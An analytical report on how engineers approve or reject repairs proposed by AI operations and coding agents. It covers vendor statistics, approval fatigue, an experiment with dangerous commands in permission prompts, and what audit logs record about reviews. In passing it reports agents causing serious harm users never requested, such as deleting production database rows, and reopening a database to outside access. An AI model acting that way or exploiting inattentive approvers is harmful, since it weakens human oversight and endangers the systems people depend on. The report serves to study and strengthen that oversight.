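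People can take their time over Greenlight's rules, as they can with a repair process approved in advance, and they can also see which past calls a rule would have blocked. This preview is useful for finding rules that are too strict, because the team will recognise ordinary repairs among the blocked calls. It is less useful for finding rules that are too loose, because if the log contains no dangerous calls, a rule that would let one through looks the same as a rule that would stop it.

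A mistake in a rule also lasts longer than a mistake in one approval, since it affects every later call. After deployment, a team can give Greenlight records of recent agent activity, and it uses them to propose new rules for approval. AWS expects Greenlight to need less human involvement over time as a result. But those records may include faulty repairs that someone approved without looking closely. A language model that drafts rules from forty restarts approved this way could well propose a rule that allows more of them.

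## What have vendors and customers published about approval rates?

Microsoft, AWS and Datadog have not published approval rates for their operations agents. They also haven't published counts of edited, denied or reversed proposals, which would be useful because a team that undoes a repair soon after approving it didn't really want it. The figures they have published instead cover the number of incidents, how quickly services recover, and how engineers rate the diagnosis.

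Microsoft's best-known figures come from *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026), an April post about the company's use of the agent on its own services. AWS publishes its figures on a page of customer stories, and Datadog publishes testimonials on its *Bits AI SRE* product page.

| Product | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | More than 35,000 incidents "handled autonomously" in nine months | Number of incidents inside Microsoft |
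| Azure SRE Agent | 89% positive responses from engineers on Azure Container Apps | Opinions of the agent's root-cause findings |
| Azure SRE Agent | Mitigation in 3 minutes on Azure App Service, against an average of 40.5 hours for human-only work | Time until an incident stops affecting users |
| AWS DevOps Agent | A median of 8.5 minutes to resolve incidents at Audible, and faster resolution than human-only work in 81% of cases | Time until an incident is over |
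| Datadog Bits | A 70% cut in repair time at iFood | Average time until an incident is over |

### Ratings and recovery times

The 89% measures engineers' ratings of diagnoses, although it looks more like an approval rate than the other figures do. An engineer can agree that a service has a memory leak but refuse to restart it because a restart won't fix the leak, or might approve a restart after a doubtful diagnosis because it will probably do no harm. AbdulAziz says the findings cover more than 90% of the service's incidents, but doesn't say how many engineers responded. If most of them rated only a few memorable investigations, the 89% may not apply to ordinary ones.

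The App Service comparison implies that incidents end about 800 times faster with the agent. A gap that large suggests the two figures cover different kinds of incident. The 40.5-hour average probably includes some faults that stayed open for many days, while 3 minutes is plausible for a routine fault with a known repair. AbdulAziz doesn't say how many incidents were involved or whether anyone approved the repairs. If someone did, they had to read the proposal and decide within those three minutes.

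Recovery times are also weak evidence of approval rates because most of the time saved comes from the agent's investigation. An engineer who rejects the agent's repair can still use its diagnosis to find a better one, so a team could deny half of the proposals and recover much faster than before.

The director of software development at Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, puts the agent's accuracy at 84%. This apparently refers to its root-cause findings, so about one diagnosis in six would be wrong. The figure helps estimate how many proposed repairs might be faulty, but not what share of them people approve. The approval rate would be 84% if Audible's engineers refused only the repairs based on a wrong diagnosis, and 100% if they accepted every repair.

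There may have been no proposals to approve. Audible describes the agent as a first responder that gives its operations team a head start, which suggests that people still make the repairs. AWS's agent couldn't change a customer's account until 25 August 2026, so any earlier figures can't include approved repairs it made there.

In figures from April and May for Amazon's advertising business, the agent produced a root-cause analysis for an average of 86% of tickets across nine teams. Investigation time fell by 58%, but the average time to resolve an incident fell by only 33%. If only the investigation got faster, its share of the total time fell from about 57% to about 36%. The other 64% includes choosing a repair, getting it approved and carrying it out. As investigations get faster, managers who want to shorten incidents further will therefore look at the approval step.

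An engineer at iFood, a Brazilian food delivery company, credits Bits with cutting the average repair time by 70% "from day one". The testimonial doesn't give the number of incidents or the original repair time. It is one of twelve on Datadog's page, nearly all of which praise Bits' diagnoses. An engineer at the energy company Energisa, for example, reports accurate root causes in under four minutes. Datadog's one-click repairs were still in preview until late November, so iFood's engineers probably made most of the repairs themselves.

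The vendors also chose which customers to feature, so a company that gave up on an agent is unlikely to appear among the customer stories. Results vary even among the more than 40 customers and partners on AWS's page. Megazone Cloud, a South Korean company that manages AWS systems for others, found the right root cause in 66–72% of 28 investigations. ServerWorks, a Japanese company in the same business, reports 100%, but from only five test scenarios. An agent that is right 55% of the time would get all five right in about one of every twenty such tests. Other figures on the page are forecasts, such as the 89% accuracy that Classmethod "anticipated" across 200 investigations.

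Zafin (2026), a Microsoft customer that makes software for banks, similarly says the agent has cut the time to triage an incident from hours to minutes and recommends actions before engineers get involved. Zafin doesn't say how many of those recommendations its engineers follow, a figure that would be close to an approval rate.

### What could "handled autonomously" mean?

Microsoft has described the work behind AbdulAziz's count of 35,000 incidents in several ways. When it released the agent to all customers in March 2026, it gave the same number but called the incidents "mitigated", and estimated that the agent was saving over 20,000 engineering hours a month. A month later, AbdulAziz estimated savings of 50,000 hours over nine months. Both estimates can be right if most of the savings came in the last few months, but Microsoft may have calculated them differently.

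In August, Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) raised the total to more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50% resolved autonomously without human intervention". Half of that total is 750,000, more than twenty times the number from the spring. Some of the increase must come from wider use, but the new total counts incidents that the agent "processed", which could include many it only looked at. "Up to 50%" could also be the rate for Microsoft's most successful service rather than the overall rate.

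Four days before that announcement, Microsoft published *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026), an engineering manager's article on the agent's design. The article describes Microsoft's production policy, which requires a person's approval before every change. At first, it is hard to see how an agent under that policy could resolve hundreds of thousands of incidents without human intervention.

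Both statements could be true if many of the incidents needed no repair. Alerts often clear by themselves, duplicate another alert, or fire because someone set a threshold too low. The agent can investigate and close such an alert without changing any Azure resources, so the approval buttons never appear.

Microsoft may also count an incident as autonomous when a person did nothing but approve the repair. This reading fits the phrase "handled autonomously" better than "without human intervention", since even a hurried approval is an intervention. In one demonstration, Microsoft describes the agent as fixing two faults with "minimal human intervention—just approval clicks". One fault was that a web application had lost contact with its database because public access to the database server was switched off. The agent switched it back on and added a firewall rule. Companies often disable public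 access deliberately to keep attackers out, so a careful approver would want to know who had disabled it and why before reopening it.

A third possibility is that the statements cover different teams or periods. AbdulAziz writes that Microsoft uses the agent at various levels of autonomy, with people approving its actions "when required". Some internal teams may therefore be exempt from the strict policy, or may have run the agent in autonomous mode before Microsoft adopted that policy. Mehta's article is also a little inconsistent on this point. Mehta writes that the unfinished risk-scoring guard already lets the agent take low-risk actions when an incident starts and nobody is in the chat.

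A good share of the incidents were probably alerts that needed no repair, since large systems produce many such alerts. This explanation is less convincing for App Service, where mitigation in three minutes suggests that the agent usually changed something.

Nobody can calculate Microsoft's approval rate without knowing whether people approved the agent's actions. If the agent closed alerts without making a change, or ran in autonomous mode, nobody approved anything. If someone clicked to approve an action in every incident, people at Microsoft gave at least 35,000 approvals, but the company hasn't said how many proposals they rejected.

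### Counts from companies that built their own agents

A search of vendors' product pages and blogs, customers' engineering blogs and news coverage found no count of approved, edited, denied or reversed proposals for any commercial operations agent. The search did not cover academic papers, conference talks or PagerDuty's customer figures, which may contain one.

The closest thing to a published approval rate comes from Wix, a website-building platform. *When AI Becomes Your On-Call Teammate* describes AirBot, an agent the company built for its own data engineers. They maintain more than 3,500 pipelines, which are scheduled jobs that move and process data. Some of these fail every day. When one fails, AirBot reads the logs and code, looks for the cause, and either alerts the responsible team or opens a pull request with a fix.

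Wix reports that its AirBot opened 180 pull requests in 30 days and that engineers merged 28 of them, about 16%, without changing the code. The approval rate could be higher, because engineers may have merged others after editing them. Wix doesn't say how many of the remaining 152 were edited, rejected or never reviewed, but it says many of the unmerged ones were still useful as a "blueprint" for engineers who preferred to write the fix by hand.

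One of Wix's examples shows why a reviewer might hesitate to merge a fix that gets a query running. The query failed because it referenced a column, `open_date`, that didn't exist in the table. AirBot found a column named `start_date` and proposed using that instead. The query would then run, but the reviewer has to know whether the two dates mean the same thing. If they don't, the pipeline will produce wrong numbers, which are harder to notice than a failure.

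Wix also reports 66% positive feedback on AirBot. That figure mostly reflects investigations, because AirBot completed 4,200 runs in the month and opened a pull request in only about 4% of them. The two percentages therefore can't be compared directly. Still, they are a reason not to infer an approval rate from a satisfaction score like Microsoft's 89%, since engineers can value an agent's help while rarely releasing its changes as written.

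AirBot wrote its fixes with Claude 4.5 Opus, which is several releases old by now, and a current model might well get more of them merged. But the kind of work seems to matter at least as much as the model. In another project, Wix uses a coding agent for migrations, planned updates that it applies to many of the company's services. Engineers merged 88% of those pull requests without manual changes. A migration repeats much the same edit in one service after another, and the team can refine its instructions after the first few. A repair starts from a fault that someone may be seeing for the first time. (Wix also merges some low-risk migrations automatically, so the 88% may include changes that nobody read.)

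Approval rates inside one company were 16% and 88%, so a single rate for a product like Azure SRE Agent would mean very little. A customer that used it mainly to restart test servers would probably approve a far larger share of its proposals than one that used it to change database settings, even if the agent were equally good at both. To be useful, the rate would need to be broken down by type of repair.

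Somarouthu gives a rougher figure for the triage agent of the AWS team behind Kiro, reporting "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs". The correction rate could therefore be anything from about 1% to almost half. The agent saves each correction and applies it in every later session, so an engineer may have to correct a recurring mistake only once. Because the agent can only read from the team's AWS accounts, these are corrections to its triage, not refusals of a repair.

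### Surveys of company policy

Surveys can at least show how many companies require approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. They asked whether organisations let agents put code or system changes into production on the strength of automated tests alone, without human review. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the answers changed sharply within a month:

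| Policy on unreviewed production changes | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some, or are building towards it within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The 56% in August is made up of 32% who already let particular low-risk agents or changes skip human review and 24% who were still working towards this.

Plumb interprets the fall as a real shift among the organisations surveyed. The share also fell among respondents with the final say over buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so having more of them in the August survey wouldn't by itself explain the drop. But company policy rarely changes that much in a month, and the two surveys had separate, self-selected groups of respondents, with 140 in August. Some of the drop may therefore come from differences in who answered, and the August figures are better treated as a rough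 snapshot than as the end of a trend.

Respondents had reason to be careful. Of those whose organisations test AI agents and features before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. When VentureBeat asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, the most common answer was human review, at 30%.

A survey by Riverbed, which sells monitoring software, suggests that companies want both autonomy and human approval. *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that 90% plan to pursue autonomous IT and 77% require human approval. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 67% gave both answers. They may hope to drop approval later, or they may use "autonomous" to describe an agent that does all the work except making decisions.

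The VentureBeat and Riverbed surveys record what companies require, so a company whose engineers study every proposal would give the same answers as one whose engineers approve everything within two seconds. The best published evidence on how people's behavior compares with the rules comes from software development.

### How often do people approve a coding agent's requests?

Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic has published how often users approve these requests, which no operations vendor has done. In March 2026 it reported 93%, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

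If Anthropic measured both figures the same way, refusals fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Claude may have been proposing better commands by then, or users may have been reading them less carefully. Anthropic suspects that habit plays a large part. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the problem approval fatigue.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Once per session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

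Together these results show that little can be learned about an agent from a 97% approval rate. If real users catch faulty commands as rarely as the testers did and never refuse a sound one, then by the approval-rate formula about 22% of the commands could be faulty. If all the refusals were of sound commands, none would be faulty. The share could also be anywhere in between, and the testers' catch rate may not apply to real users or to less obvious faults.

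Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier allows or blocks each command. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, and let through only six that a tester had refused. Mehta cites auto mode as a precedent for the risk-scoring guard that Microsoft is building.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work. Anthropic published all of these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an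 interest in manual approval looking bad. But a modest bias couldn't account for a gap as wide as the one in the experiment.

### Would the same happen with an operations agent?

The biggest difference is probably the number of requests. Anthropic writes that a developer using Claude Code can face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. AirBot's 180 pull requests in a month average three for each of the 60 data engineers. At that rate, an engineer would need well over a year to see 50, so approval would be unlikely to become automatic. Having fewer requests removes only part of the concern, though, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

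The requests also differ. Many of Claude Code's prompts are for safe, routine commands that people are right to approve. Azure SRE Agent reads data without approval, so a larger share of the requests its approvers see can do damage. Claude Code users can also write rules that allow chosen commands without a prompt, and about half of command-line users have done so. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

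An operations proposal usually arrives with a diagnosis and evidence, which makes it more like a plan in Claude Code than a single command. Claude can present a plan before a large task for the user to accept or reject. Users reject 39% of plans, about thirteen times the rate at which the same users reject single commands. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted. Operations engineers might be just as critical of a mitigation plan with several stages, but much less critical of a single restart with an "Approve" button beside it.

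A developer who rejects a plan loses little time, because Claude will write another in a minute or so. An on-call engineer who rejects a repair may leave customers unable to pay while they look for a better one. That pressure would raise approval rates, particularly at night. The engineer is also less likely to know the system, since a developer has usually chosen the task and been working on the code all day.

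An on-call engineer has more at stake than the testers, who weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command. An engineer who approves a repair to a live payment system may have to explain the resulting outage to colleagues the next morning, which could make them read more closely. Anthropic seems to expect this, because it still recommends after these results that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Operations agents propose these kinds of changes, but no vendor has yet published an experiment like Anthropic's to measure how many bad ones an on-call engineer would catch.

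## What do the products record about a review, and what can be worked out from it?

Software can record how long an engineer took to decide, which evidence they opened, and whether they asked questions, edited the proposal or denied it. Later entries may show that someone reversed the repair. Software can't observe how much the engineer read or understood before clicking Approve, so a company that wants to know how carefully its engineers review proposals has to infer it from these records. Each product keeps a different set of them.

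### Published accounts of an approval

The fullest account comes from Samaddar (2026), in *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent*, the Microsoft demonstration in which people contributed "just approval clicks". Samaddar staged two faults on 4 February 2026 and approved three requests from the agent:

| Request | Wait for approval | What the agent had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Open a database to Azure services | 6 minutes | The root cause and three possible repairs |
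| List the busiest processes on a virtual machine | 32 minutes | A command that only reads |
| Stop two of those processes | 1 minute | The two processes and how much processor time each had used |

For the database, the agent compared three repairs by speed and security, and Samaddar chose the fastest, which lets in traffic from any Azure service. The post warns readers to use one of the stricter options in production.

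The longest wait, 32 minutes, was for the least risky request. Listing processes changes nothing, but the agent probably had to ask because it used Run Command, an Azure feature that can run any script on a machine. Samaddar counts the whole wait as "human time required", but the post doesn't record when anyone first looked at the request, so most of that time may have passed before anybody saw it.

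The one-minute approval is also hard to interpret. Samaddar had started the two runaway processes and written the instructions the agent used to recognise them, so a minute was plenty. Samaddar had also disabled public access to the database with a script, and so already knew who had done it and why. The agent's published investigation doesn't include a search for that information.

Customers have written very little about how they review proposals. AWS, for example, published Audible's account for its figures on speed. Takayama gives more detail about approving the network route in August. The screenshots of the approval request and the finished repair were taken just under three minutes apart, according to the times in their filenames. In the article, Takayama checks the agent's temporary permissions before approving, but the screenshot of that check was taken 23 minutes after the repair.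 Takayama may have gone back for a clearer picture. To know what an approver had seen before approving, a company would need a log of when they opened each piece of evidence.

### Azure's event log

Microsoft's *Audit agent actions* lists nine types of event that Azure SRE Agent logs automatically. One of them, `ApprovalDecision`, covers both approvals and rejections, so a customer can calculate an approval rate. Others cover the agent's chat responses and the Azure commands it runs.

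Every event has a timestamp and the ID of its conversation. A customer can estimate how long a decision took by subtracting the time of the response containing the proposal from the time of the decision in the same conversation. If the agent sent further responses in between, the approver probably asked it something.

It is less clear whether the log includes the approver's name. Microsoft doesn't list the fields of an approval event. Its separate description of the audit trail for repairs gives the identity as "the agent and managed identity", which would be the same whoever approved the repair. The approval event may well include the name, and a customer can check by approving a harmless test action and running Microsoft's sample query, which returns all the event's details. None of the nine event types covers a person opening a chart or a log.

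The incident records have two other fields, which record whether the agent ended the incident and whether it worked in review or autonomous mode. A customer can therefore count the incidents the agent resolved in each mode. Microsoft could do the same for its own services, which would show how much of the work it calls "handled autonomously" took place in autonomous mode.

Azure's agent also generates Session Insights, which are summaries of its completed work. They include a timeline, an assessment of what went well or badly, and any user comments, according to Microsoft's *Review agent insights*. The summary for the database fault included praise for the agent's "targeted remediation" and criticism of a failed query. The published extract doesn't mention that the approver had picked the least secure of the three options.

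Matching an approval to its effects is harder when the agent works in another company's cloud. In AWS's logs, the agent's session name "is stable per agent, not per investigation", so an auditor would have to match a change in AWS to an approval in Azure by comparing times.

### Broader approvals in AWS

When AWS's agent pauses for approval, the engineer's decision goes back to it as a message that lets it resume, according to AWS's *SendMessageContext*. According to *ApprovalAction*, that decision contains the verdict, identifiers for the request and the paused call, and optionally the text of the button the engineer chose, such as "Approve Exact" or "Approve Broader".

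According to AWS's command reference, an approval can cover either a single call or every matching call for up to four hours. The approver can specify the operation and the resources, and can use a wildcard to cover several resources at once. The separate approval for each write that Takayama saw in August is now one of two options.

One approval can cover many changes, which affects any count based on approvals. If an engineer makes one broad approval and the agent then changes twelve route tables, the log contains one decision and twelve changes. A company should count approvals and changes separately. It could also compare what the agent requested with what the engineer approved, since a narrower approval is a sign that the engineer read the request.

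AWS lets an engineer give a reason for a rejection but ignores any reason sent with an approval. After an outage, investigators would mostly want to know why somebody approved the change that caused it, and they would have to ask that person.

Reversals are easier to find. AWS attributes the agent's actions in CloudTrail, its log of operations in a customer's account, which also covers changes that people make. If the agent adds a route at 3:10 and an engineer removes it at 3:25, both changes should appear there. For the version of the agent that customers activate through AWS Support, AWS also describes a journal that nobody can alter. Since June, customers have been able to label the agent's tasks by hand and build dashboards to track their quality (AWS, 2026). A team could use the labels to mark repairs that it later regretted.

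These references define what the service accepts, so AWS probably stores more than they list. For instance, the decision message has no field for the time, but the service can log the time when the message arrives. AWS was also still revising the agent's documentation in late November.

### Datadog and PagerDuty

Datadog keeps an Action History for Bits. Each entry shows the action's status, its start and end times, the guardrail that covered it, who initiated it, and a link to the investigation behind it, where an auditor can see what evidence was available. The entry's "duration" is how long the action took to run, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent deciding.

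Datadog describes Action History as a record of actions that Bits has taken, so it may not include proposals that engineers denied or ignored. Without those proposals, a customer can't calculate an approval rate. Bits also has no obvious way to detect whether an engineer corrected a manual recommendation before running it.

PagerDuty logs each workflow run in the incident's timeline. Workato's *PagerDuty Connector*, a guide from a company that links business software, lists the fields of a log entry, including its type, summary, time and creator. But the published procedure has no button for refusing a recommended workflow, so a responder who decides against one just doesn't run it. Someone who studied the recommendation and rejected it may therefore leave the same record as someone who never saw it.

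PagerDuty documents some traces that the other vendors don't. When an incident ends, Paige saves "key user interactions" and log searches. Responders can also rate its answers and report whether a suggested step worked. These could show what a responder asked before acting, but they make a poor audit record because Paige keeps only what it selects as useful for later, and customers can edit or delete what it saves.

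| Trace | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent | Datadog Bits | PagerDuty Paige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Logged as an event | Sent with an optional reason | Not documented | No separate step |
| Decision time | Can be estimated from the conversation | Needs the times of the request and the reply | Only the action's start time is documented | Only the time of the timeline entry is documented |
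| Questions | Suggested by extra responses | Not documented | Not documented | Some saved when the incident ends |
| Evidence opened | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Reversal | In the command log, if the agent made it | In CloudTrail | In Action History, if Bits made it | In the timeline, if a workflow made it |

A product may still have data listed as "not documented". A customer can check by staging a proposal, opening the evidence, asking a question, waiting five minutes, denying the proposal and seeing what appears in the log.

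### Elastic's approval record

Elastic has published a sample approval step that keeps the whole decision together. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* argues that one record should join the evidence, the exact action, the person who decided, the deadline and the outcome. In the sample, checkout requests fail because one server has out-of-date prices in its cache:

1. A workflow collects the matching errors from the last 30 minutes, and an agent analyses them.
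2. The workflow saves the analysis to a case before it asks anyone for a decision.
3. It pauses and shows a form with the number of errors, the server, the proposed action and the expected effect.
4. The reviewer approves or declines, and can add notes.
5. After an approval, the workflow simulates clearing the cache, counts recent errors and adds the result to the case. If the reviewer declines, it saves the decision and runs nothing.

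The whole run expires after 30 minutes, so nobody can approve the action the next morning based on old evidence. Elastic warns that without a limit, the pause would last indefinitely. A declined proposal leaves as full a record as an approved one, so the approval rate is easy to calculate.

The sample has some gaps that a team should fix before using it. The comment it adds to the case contains the reviewer's notes but not their name. An example Slack message puts those notes after "Approved by", so it names the approver only if they typed their own name. The check for recent errors covers the last five minutes and runs straight after the action, so it could count errors from before the repair. The form includes an instruction to read the agent's analysis, but the workflow doesn't record whether the reviewer opened it, so Elastic's record shows what evidence they had, which may be much more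 than they read.

Elastic advises that before teams drop approval for a type of incident, they measure how often reviewers accept, edit or decline proposals, how often repairs work and how often someone rolls them back. It also recommends tracking approval age, the time a proposal waits for an answer, so that people respond before the evidence is out of date. Short waits are good for that purpose, but a manager who rewards them may also be rewarding reviewers who don't read the proposals.

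### A log of 50 proposals

Suppose a team builds its own log, which includes the moment when an approver first opens the evidence. These 50 proposals are made up:

| Repair | Proposals | Approved | Decided before opening the evidence | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | 24 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Add capacity | 14 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Change a database setting | 12 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **50** | **46** | **30** | **4** |

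The approval rate is 46 out of 50, or 92%. Approvers decided 30 of the 50 proposals, or 60%, before opening the evidence. The team later reversed 4 of the 46 approved repairs, or 8.7%.

The median decision time is the midpoint between the 25th and 26th fastest decisions. Suppose every restart took 20 seconds or less and the next two decisions took 22 and 26 seconds, making the median 24 seconds. This median mostly reflects how many restarts the team handled, and it would rise if there were fewer, even if nobody reviewed anything differently.

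The approval rate is more informative when split by whether anyone opened the evidence. If all four denials came after someone had opened it, the team approved 16 of the 20 proposals it examined, or 80%, and all 30 of those it didn't. As the approval-rate formula showed earlier, the overall rate of 92% could by itself reflect either a good agent or inattentive reviewers.

The 8.7% reversal rate is too low in one respect, because it includes restarts, which nobody can undo. Only the 22 approved capacity and database changes were reversible, and the team reversed 18% of those. The rate may be too high in another respect, because the team might have removed the extra capacity as planned when a busy period ended.

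Suppose the three reversed database changes were all among the four, out of nine, that someone approved without opening the evidence. If reading the evidence had no bearing on reversals, this would happen about 5% of the time (4 of the 84 ways to pick three changes from nine). That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that reading would have prevented the mistakes. The four unexamined changes may have come during the worst outages, when engineers have less time to read and agents have harder problems to solve.

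The team must also decide whether to count proposals that nobody answered. If another five had expired, the approval rate would be 92% among the proposals that people decided, but 84% among all 55.

### What a fast approval can mean

Microsoft's sample proposal for restarting prod-api is about 30 words long, and the evidence appears in the same message as the Approve and Deny buttons. At four words a second, it takes about eight seconds to read. An engineer who handled the same fault last month could therefore read everything, recognise the repair and approve it within ten seconds. They wouldn't need to open anything else, so the example team's log would record this as a decision made before opening the evidence.

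An engineer who clicked without reading would leave the same entry. Even the engineer who read the whole message may have missed the likely memory leak, because ten seconds is not enough time to examine the graph.

The time between a proposal and a decision is the most that somebody could have spent reading the proposal. A 600-word mitigation plan takes about two and a half minutes to read at the same speed, so someone who approved it in ten seconds didn't read it all in that time, although they may have followed the investigation as it ran. A long wait, such as Samaddar's 32 minutes, proves much less because it could have included a careful review or none at all.

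Comparing how long one person takes over different approvals can suggest whether they are reading the requests. If an engineer usually approves a restart in ten seconds but takes two minutes when the agent names a different cluster, they have probably noticed the difference. If they take ten seconds every time, whatever the target or the risk, they may have stopped reading.

A team can test this more directly by showing engineers some faulty proposals that can't run even if approved, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Of 20 such proposals, a reviewer who catches 90% of faults would deny about 18, and one who catches 40% would deny about 8. The team should run the test in a practice exercise, because a fake proposal during a real outage would waste the engineer's time.
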